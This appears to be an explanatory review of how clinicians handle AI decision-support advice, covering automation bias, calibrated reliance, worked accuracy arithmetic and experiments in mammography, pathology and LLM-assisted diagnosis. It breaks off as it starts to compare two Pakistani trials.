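# Preparing Clinicians to Question AI Advice: Training, Workplace Culture and Investment in People

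## What is a clinician being asked to do when told to check the AI?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician advice, alerts or risk scores about a patient. The most familiar example is the warning that pops up when a doctor prescribes two drugs that should not be taken together. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI). They learn patterns from large collections of scans, patient records or text, and use those patterns to produce a suspected diagnosis, the probability of an illness or a written recommendation. The clinician usually makes the final decision and is therefore also expected to catch the software's mistakes.

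The job of checking AI has spread quickly. More than 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* use AI in their professional work, double the share in 2023. Most of that use is still documentation and summarizing, but nearly 40% now have AI summarize research and standards of care, which is much closer to advice. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, says the clinician's role is shifting from decision-maker to reviewer. The software flags a possible lung cancer, estimates the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or drafts a message to a patient, and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises the result. AHRQ calls the clinician "the final filter". The arrangement depends on people reviewing such output well and consistently, which AHRQ notes they don't always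 do.

### How much work a check takes

The instruction to "check the AI" can involve very different amounts of work, depending on what the software shows the clinician.

A mark on an image is the AI output that takes the least effort to check. During a colonoscopy, detection software can highlight a spot on the video that may be a polyp, and the doctor looks at the spot. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, attributes this ease to the form of the output, which points to one place and leaves the conclusion to the clinician. But when the software marks nothing, the clinician can check it only by reading the whole image as if the software were not there.

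Alerts and risk scores vary more in how easily a clinician can check them. A prescribing alert names a drug and a reason, so the prescriber can look both up in a minute or two. A sepsis score is harder to check because it combines many values from the record into one number about a condition that may not yet be visible. The clinician can examine the patient and reread the laboratory results, but some of the evidence arrives only later. Clinicians also see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot work out at the bedside how often the system is right or how many cases it misses. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that hundreds of US hospitals were using before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had caught a third of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

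Clinicians may also be asked to check written advice from a large language model (LLM), an AI system, such as ChatGPT, that learns from text and answers questions in fluent prose. Given a patient's history, an LLM can list likely diagnoses with reasons for each. Sánchez suggests that checking this list takes much the same reasoning as working out the diagnosis from scratch. He calls this a hypothesis, but it is hard to see how it could be far wrong. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-written reports on patients with long-term illnesses and raised one minor concern in 24 cases. They still felt they had to read every report in full, because they would be held accountable for any harm to the patient.

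Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, explain why some AI advice takes much more effort to check than other advice. In their example, finding a way through a maze takes a long search, but anyone can trace a path the AI has drawn and see whether it works. They argue that AI advice lets a person do better than either the person or the machine alone only when it comes with something like the drawn path. Most AI explanations instead highlight words or list the factors that weighed most in a score. These describe how the system reached its answer but don't show whether it is correct, because a system can cite sensible factors for a wrong answer or silly ones for a right answer. Even in the maze, the check works in only one direction, since a drawn path that hits a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. Much the same is true of the colonoscopy, where a clinician can easily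 dismiss a mark on a harmless fold of bowel, but doing so does not show that the bowel is clear.

### Names for the ways it goes wrong

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. As computers took over navigation and fault detection in the cockpit, psychologists working with NASA noticed that the new aids removed some human errors and introduced others. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Put plainly, automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

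In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment that illustrates the researchers' concern. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events that required a response, and half of the students had an automated aid. The aid failed to flag six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could fail but that their gauges could not. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid improved the overall score, which was 88.67 with it and 83.68 without it, but made students do much worse on the events where it failed.

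Researchers carried the terms over to medicine. A *commission error* is acting on wrong advice from a machine. For example, the computer attached to an electrocardiogram might wrongly report atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and lead the doctor to start a blood thinner. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted such false readings in a quarter of cases. Withholding treatment because of wrong advice also counts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 senior medical students prescribe on a simulated system and counted a commission error whenever a false alert led a student to leave out a safe medicine.

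An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the same simulation, each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for them. Sometimes the system raised no alert, and a student who then prescribed the medicine made an omission error. AHRQ lists a related problem, automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly, especially one that rarely fails.

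*Under-reliance* is the opposite failure, in which a clinician rejects or ignores correct machine advice. Some of the students received a correct warning about a dangerous medicine and prescribed it anyway, typing in a reason such as "patient usual dose". A clinician's decision to act against the AI's recommendation is called an *override*. Overrides are not always mistakes, but these were because the alert was right.

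*Calibrated reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the prescribing task, for example, a student sees an alert, finds no such interaction in the drug reference and prescribes the medicine. At the next alert, the reference confirms the danger and the student takes the medicine off the list. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls this "appropriate reliance" and divides it into telling right advice from wrong and then acting on the difference. The second part is easy to forget, but a junior doctor may well suspect that the software is wrong and still go along with it.

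The problem with this definition, which Fok and Weld stress, is that nobody at the bedside yet knows whether the advice is right. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to follow the AI when unsure. Scoring by outcome would still count the rare case where the AI errs as over-reliance. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the person relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. That seems the fairer way to judge a single decision. But when the experimenter knows the answers, scoring by outcome over many cases is still a workable way to measure how well a group of clinicians tells good advice from bad.

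### What suspicion costs

Automation bias and under-reliance pull against each other, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *a* be the probability that the clinician's final answer is right when the AI is right, and *r* the probability that it is right when the AI is wrong. Then the accuracy of clinician and AI together is

accuracy = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

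Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a clinician ends up right 95% of the time when the AI is right (*a* = 0.95) but only 30% of the time when it is wrong (*r* = 0.30). The clinician's accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885, or 88.5%. The AI alone would be right 90% of the time, so this clinician's checking does slight net harm. If a course that teaches suspicion of the AI doubles *r* to 0.60 but lowers *a* to 0.88, accuracy falls to 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.852, or 85.2%.

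It is easier to see why with 1,000 patients.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, final answer right | 855 | 792 |
| AI right, final answer wrong | 45 | 108 |
| AI wrong, final answer right | 30 | 60 |
| AI wrong, final answer wrong | 70 | 40 |
| Total right | 885 | 852 |

The course rescues 30 patients from the AI's mistakes but loses 63 whom the AI had got right. It would have broken even if *a* had fallen by only about 3.3 points, to 91.7%. In general, the largest tolerable fall in *a* equals the rise in *r* multiplied by (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is one ninth here. The more accurate the AI, the less clinicians can wrongly doubt it before the course does more harm than good. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people taking AI advice, four of them medical, in which the AI was right 77% of the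 time. At that accuracy, the same 30-point rise in *r* would offset a fall in *a* of about 9 points. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, it would offset a fall of only 0.3 points.

Berger and colleagues also make it possible to look inside *a* and *r*. Their model covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that people never change their minds when the AI agrees with them. Write *h* for the probability that the clinician would be right alone. When the AI disagrees, the clinician switches to its answer at one rate if the advice is right (the hit rate, HR) and at another if it is wrong (the false alarm rate, FAR). Their formula then regroups into

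*a* = *h* + (1 − *h*)·HR
*r* = *h*·(1 − FAR)

So *r* can never exceed *h*. Clinicians who would get 60% of cases right on their own can correct at most 60% of the AI's errors, however suspicious they become, and fewer if the AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard.

In the worked example, a clinician working alone is right 75% of the time. Before the course, this clinician switched to the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements where the AI was right and 60% of those where it was wrong. After the course, the rates were 52% and 20%. The gap between them widened from 20 points to 32, so the clinician's ability to tell good advice from bad improved, but their accuracy fell.

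Signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well an observer picks a signal out of noise, measures these two changes separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who supervise AI, and Berger and colleagues build on their approach. The quantity *d′* measures how well someone distinguishes right advice from wrong, and *c* measures whether they tend to accept advice whatever its quality (below zero) or reject it (above zero). In the example, *d′* improves from about 0.59 to 0.89, but *c* moves from −0.55 to +0.40. When the AI is more accurate than the clinician, that shift toward rejecting advice lowers the accuracy of decisions more than the better discrimination raises it.

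For the same reason, a hospital learns little by counting how often its staff override the AI. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. They reach 100% accuracy if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

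Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because some errors do more harm than others. In the 1,000-patient example, the course would be worth having if each uncorrected AI mistake did more than 2.1 times as much harm as each rejected piece of good advice (63 divided by 30). That is plausible in some settings, such as when the AI's typical mistake is to miss a cancer and needless doubt leads to one more scan. With a sepsis alert, the opposite may be true, since the worst outcome could come from dismissing a correct warning. Two groups can also reach the same accuracy with different mixtures of errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the design of an AI tool can change how much evidence people demand before they act, and that comparing accuracy alone will not reveal this change.

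A health system would want training to produce a clinician who still switches in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right, but who switches to wrong advice only 20% of the time, down from 60%. In the example, that clinician would reach 91.5% accuracy, better than the AI alone or the clinician before the course. Can training teach clinicians to doubt the AI that selectively?

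## How often do clinicians follow wrong AI advice, and why?

Published estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice range from about 7% to about 80%, and much of the difference comes from what researchers counted. In one study, experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 7% of all their decisions, a total that includes the many decisions where the AI was right. The 80% is the share of cases that inexperienced radiologists got wrong when the AI's advice was wrong. Both figures come from experiments in which no patient's care depended on the answer, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

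### Mammograms with planted errors

The 80% figure comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting a rating for every image, but the researchers had made up the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

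| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These two columns are the *a* and *r* of the earlier formula. The study could not measure *h*, the radiologists' accuracy on their own, because every image came with a suggestion. Right suggestions presumably raised accuracy in one column while wrong ones lowered it in the other, so the gap between the columns overstates how much the wrong advice reduced accuracy. Even so, trained radiologists seem very unlikely to get four mammograms in five wrong without help.

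In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did measure unaided performance. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same images with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

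On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%, or from ten cancers to between five and six. The readers were experienced and were doing their usual job when they made these omission errors.

The same readers did better with the AI on the false alarms. They correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women when working alone and 39% with the AI, even though the AI had wrongly marked every image. Low scores on the AI's marks may have reassured them. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, AuntMinnie's trade-press report on the study, describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. When the AI put three marks on the same mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers marked anything suspicious.

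Both results could also have arisen because the readers became less willing to call anyone back in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and correctly cleared more healthy women. This would be a shift in *c*, the general tendency to accept or reject, with no change in how well the readers told women with cancer from healthy women. The loss on cancers (32 points) was larger than the gain on healthy women (18 points), so this probably doesn't fully explain the results. But it is difficult to rule out because every reader worked alone first and with the AI second.

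The eye-tracking data suggest that readers searched less thoroughly with the AI. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane attributes the drop in detection to a reduced visual search when the AI's output was reassuring. He may be right, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain on its own the loss of nearly half the cancers the readers had caught. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumor and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

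Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. But if people look less at an image because the AI left it unmarked, they should also look less at healthy images that the AI correctly leaves unmarked. The test set had only six such images, too few to tell whether they do.

### Help and harm in the same experiment

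A randomized experiment measured both the benefit of good AI advice and the harm of bad advice. It ran between April 2022 and January 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read written cases of people in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They worked through two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions that the researchers had systematically biased.

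Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Standard AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. The harm from a biased prediction was therefore about four times the benefit of a standard one, so on these figures the AI would improve accuracy overall only if at least four in five of its predictions were standard.

The 11-point loss is much smaller than the losses in the mammography experiments. This may be because these clinicians could check the AI's prediction against a patient's history and blood tests, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a firm comparison.

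Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients in a simulated remote-monitoring task, rating their concern about each from 0 to 10. All of them saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes on the relevant data, both or neither. Accurate estimates improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These percentages measure changes in how well the concern ratings matched what was happening to the patients, so they can't be compared with the accuracy figures from other studies.

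### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In all of these experiments, the clinicians had to judge each piece of advice without learning how the case turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested 223 physicians in two experiments and found that most did not notice that an AI was wrong even when they saw the results of following it, patient after patient.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug that was still in development. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20%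 of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they were treated. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
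|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians estimated the working drug's effectiveness almost exactly for patients the AI had labelled less sensitive, but overrated it for everyone else. They had also withheld the drug from nearly half of the "less sensitive" group only because of the label, even though it worked.

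Physicians who followed the label also saw less of the evidence against it. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, far too few to show what difference the drug made. Other evidence was easier to see. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover.

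Vinas and colleagues concede that the physicians may have been behaving sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was tested or experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a fair defense of the first few decisions, but it works less well for the final ratings, in which the physicians judged the drug and not whether to trust the AI. The participants were also online volunteers who said they were doctors, and the study had no group without labels to show how much the physicians would have overrated a useless drug anyway.

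In the first experiment, physicians who thought well of AI, or who rated this AI as reliable, were no more influenced by the labels than the others. This gives reason to doubt that changing attitudes would fix the problem. The second experiment did not include questions about these opinions.

### Checking is harder than agreeing

The most obvious cause is effort. Nobody has directly tested Sánchez's hypothesis that clinicians defer when advice takes a lot of effort to check, but the NHS results fit it rather well. As with polyps in a colonoscopy, checking a mark is quicker than checking whether one is missing, and the readers did worse on the unmarked cancers.

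*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports similar patterns in studies of people who use AI to analyze data. People rely on the AI more as the number of variables grows. When searching text or images, tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted.

The Lyndsay syndrome experiments fit less well, because the physicians saw the evidence after every decision without having to look for it. Still, keeping track of four recovery rates over 60 patients takes some effort. It would be interesting to know whether a running tally on the screen would have changed their minds.

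### A good first impression

Dratsch and colleagues began by showing radiologists ten correct suggestions, which Sánchez says served to establish the system's credibility. This could plausibly lead to misplaced trust, and it resembles what happens in a hospital, where a new tool may work well for months. But every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment did not measure how much difference they made.

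Later work suggests that clinicians can follow wrong AI advice even without a good first impression of the system. The physicians treating Lyndsay syndrome had no record of success to go on, but the labels still swayed them. The NHS readers had little experience of reading with AI. A long run of good advice could still make matters worse. In an editorial on the NHS study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser worries that readers who are used to a reliable system may not notice when an update to the software or the mammography machine changes its performance.

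### Anchoring and time pressure

Clinicians often adopt part of the AI's answer without adopting all of it. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a piece of information that one has already seen. When the answer is a number, there is a simple way to measure the pull. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

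A doctor who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely).

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how much AI advice influenced estimates in pathology, the examination of tissue samples. Twenty-eight specialists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI model. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the specialists' earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44.

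Giving advice nearly half the weight can be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates usually beats relying on one. But the specialists also moved toward the AI when it was inaccurate, though less than when it was accurate. Their estimates still improved overall. With no time limit, their average error fell from 13.55 percentage points alone to 11.74 with the AI.

The 7% figure comes from this experiment. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 560 decisions with the AI, specialists switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Dividing 38 by 560 gives about 7%, which Rosbach and colleagues note is within the 6% to 11% range that a 2012 review found for older decision support. The agreement is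 reassuring, but the rate would be higher if it were calculated only from decisions in which the specialist had been right and the AI was wrong.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Specialists abandoned correct answers equally often with and without it (19 times in 280 decisions in each condition). When they did, their final answers were off by an average of 27.79 percentage points with the countdown and 19.42 without it, though with so few cases this difference could be luck. The average weight they gave the AI, measured on a slightly different scale, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase. A countdown doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients still waiting. Earlier studies outside medicine have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more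 or less.

### Experience helps, up to a point

Experience is the best-supported protection against wrong advice. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. More experienced pathologists gave the AI less weight. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the same pattern among nine readers who looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless vessel as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers' ratings of "unremarkable" fell from 19 in 30 to 7 in 30. Moderately experienced readers' ratings fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers' stayed at 19.

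Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper divide between junior and senior residents in a study of 20 radiology residents in Ankara. The residents read written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and chose what to do next. Residents in their first three years chose correctly 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cases where the patient had cancer, their share of correct choices fell from 92% with right estimates to 48% with wrong ones. Senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with right ones (90.7%).

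Residents in Ankara resisted wrong advice more often than the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who got more than half of such cases wrong, probably because the Ankara errors were easier to spot. The wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points away from the right ones, and the case description had already put the findings into words. Senior residents seem to have noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for junior residents. Experience may help mainly with errors that clinicians can detect using their knowledge.

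In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge children's records with and without AI support. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 66.67% of the time. But only about half of the participants saw wrong advice, each in a single case, so these percentages are based on a handful of decisions.

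*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a larger experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for simulated patients. AI suggestions shifted their prescriptions considerably, and neither years of practice nor attitudes to AI predicted the size of the shift. However, the experiment measured influence, which can include appropriate moves toward good suggestions.

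Feeling confident does little to protect clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Leroy and colleagues found that clinicians were about as confident when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The pathologists' confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 when they used the AI, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more weight they gave its advice. Greater confidence in their unaided judgment was associated with slightly less reliance on the AI.

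### Explanations have not rescued people from errors

A popular remedy is to include an explanation with the AI's advice, and US regulators have encouraged this. In theory, a doctor who sees that a pneumonia prediction depends on an irrelevant part of the X-ray will reject the prediction.

The experiment with 457 US clinicians tested the idea by showing half of them image-based explanations alongside the AI's predictions. When the predictions were biased, accuracy fell 9.1 points below the unaided baseline for clinicians who saw explanations and 11.3 points for those who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point harm to a 7.2-point benefit. A modest benefit is possible, but explanations did not remove the problem.

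At Ohio State, the AI's notes on the patient's data sometimes gave evidence against its own estimate. An attentive student could have used them to catch the error, but few seem to have done so. The estimate appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the bar "swept everything else away". AI suggestions with simple explanations influenced the intensive care doctors no more than suggestions without them. There was also no relation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

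Some critics go further and argue that explanations make people trust wrong answers more. Sánchez reasons that most explanations are approximations produced after the prediction, that small changes in the input can alter them, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation could therefore raise trust without helping the clinician tell right from wrong. This worry is reasonable, but the experiments here give it little direct support because they show only that explanations failed to help, not that they did harm.

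### Would a colleague's wrong advice do the same?

Wrong advice may do about as much damage when it is attributed to a human expert as when it is attributed to an AI. Sánchez describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received identical wrong advice attributed to one or the other. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their own experiment with members of the public, without saying the labels came from an AI, and found the same pattern.

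Other evidence shows clinicians treating the two sources differently, and not always in the machine's favor. The intensive care doctors shifted their doses significantly toward AI suggestions but not toward doses that other doctors had prescribed. In breast screening, the opposite happened. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* looked at what a second reader does after a wrong first reading. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the wrong reading came from an AI as when it came from a person. (The AI arrangement was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.)

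Much of what researchers call automation bias may be the ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure. Getting the advice from a machine seems to strengthen that habit in some settings and weaken it in others.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

The experiments used far more wrong advice than clinicians would normally meet. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main test in Dratsch's study, 47% in the NHS study, and half in both the Ankara study and the US hospital experiment. Sánchez reports that a large Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening had about eight cancers per 1,000 women, including those found between screenings. Even an AI that missed all of them would miss only about eight cancers per 1,000 women, while the NHS test set had the equivalent of 233 missed cancers per 1,000 images.

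Researchers include more AI errors in these studies than clinicians would see in practice because, at realistic rates, a reader would need to examine thousands of images to encounter a useful number of errors. The resulting figures estimate what happens when the AI is wrong, so estimating the total harm also requires knowing how often it is wrong. Suppose that an AI misses one cancer in ten and that readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those cancers, as in the NHS study. The loss would be about three cancers in every 100. Better detection of the other 90 might or might not outweigh that loss, depending on the system.

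*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* reports a more favorable result, with radiologists more accurate overall when they used an approved AI product than when they read mammograms alone. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and the study planted no errors in the AI's advice.

It is hard to say whether the artificial conditions of these experiments increase or reduce deference to AI. Frequent errors might make participants more wary than they would be in a clinic where the AI is nearly always right. But participants may also check less carefully than they would at work, because nobody gets hurt and nobody has to answer for the outcome. Most of the evidence also concerns marks, scores and labels rather than written advice, though physicians in Lahore reasoned less accurately when an LLM gave them wrong suggestions.

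Ziadeh and Knoche think low stakes explain much of the automation bias found in studies. Of the studies they reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to finish quickly. Two more gave people with medical or other expertise an unfamiliar job, such as sorting medical articles by topic. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

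The 7% among pathologists and the steadiness of the most experienced aneurysm readers fit that account, but the NHS result does not. The NHS readers were specialists with a median of 14 years' experience, and they were doing their usual work, yet they still missed most of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

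## Does teaching clinicians about AI help them catch its mistakes?

Nobody yet knows how much a course about AI helps clinicians catch its mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign clinicians to take the course or not, then test both groups on AI advice that is sometimes wrong. No published trial appears to have done this. The closest trials in medicine are two from Pakistan, but every physician in both had already taken AI literacy training, which teaches how AI systems work, how they fail and how to judge their output. Without an untrained group for comparison, these trials can't show whether such training is useless or essential, though readers have drawn both conclusions.

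### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) ran the newer trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026). They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts for them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases (vignettes). They could use ordinary medical references and, if they chose, read a recommendation on each case from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

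Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's public record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

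According to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants named three possible diagnoses for each patient, listed findings for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Someone who chose the wrong diagnosis could still earn points for sensible reasoning. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice a participant had seen.

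| | Unaltered advice | Planted errors in half the cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for the likeliest diagnosis alone | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' scores. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would be if the groups were otherwise alike. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 physicians in each, chance can easily give one group the stronger doctors. An adjusted gap larger than the raw one suggests that the group with the planted errors had a slight advantage to begin with, which hid part of the damage. The confidence interval for the adjusted gap in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points and includes the raw gap, so the choice between the two figures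 matters little.

Both gaps are averages over all six cases, but only three had flawed advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the flawed cases was twice as large, at about 23 points on the raw figures or 28 on the adjusted ones. On the same assumption, the score for the most likely diagnosis would have been about 62% on the flawed cases, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered advice. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as expected if some physicians caught the errors and others based their whole answers on them.

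The assumption behind this arithmetic could be wrong, because a physician who notices one planted error may start to doubt the AI's sound advice too, and do worse on the cases where it was right. Part of the gap would then come from under-reliance, which an overall score cannot separate from automation bias.

NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The others didn't read its advice, so the effect of wrong advice on physicians who did was probably larger than the averages suggest.

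### The groups that nobody tested

The comparison group had unaltered AI advice on every case, so the 14 points combine the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice that the other group missed. They don't measure how much worse wrong advice made physicians than they would have been on their own.

The US hospital experiment with 457 clinicians included cases without AI, so its results can separate harm from missed benefit. Of the 14.2-point gap between standard and biased predictions, 11.3 points were harm and 2.9 were missed benefit. The Lahore gap must contain some of each, but missed benefit could be a much larger share, because GPT-4o seems to have helped physicians in Pakistan a great deal.

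The evidence for that benefit comes from the same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and was later published in *Nature Health*. According to the trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), all participants were trained first, and only their subsequent access to ChatGPT was randomized. Of the 60 physicians who enrolled, 58 finished. Those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

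GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians may have rejected good advice, asked the chatbot poor questions, or copied too little of its reasoning into their answers. They still outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

Putting the two trials together shows what is missing.

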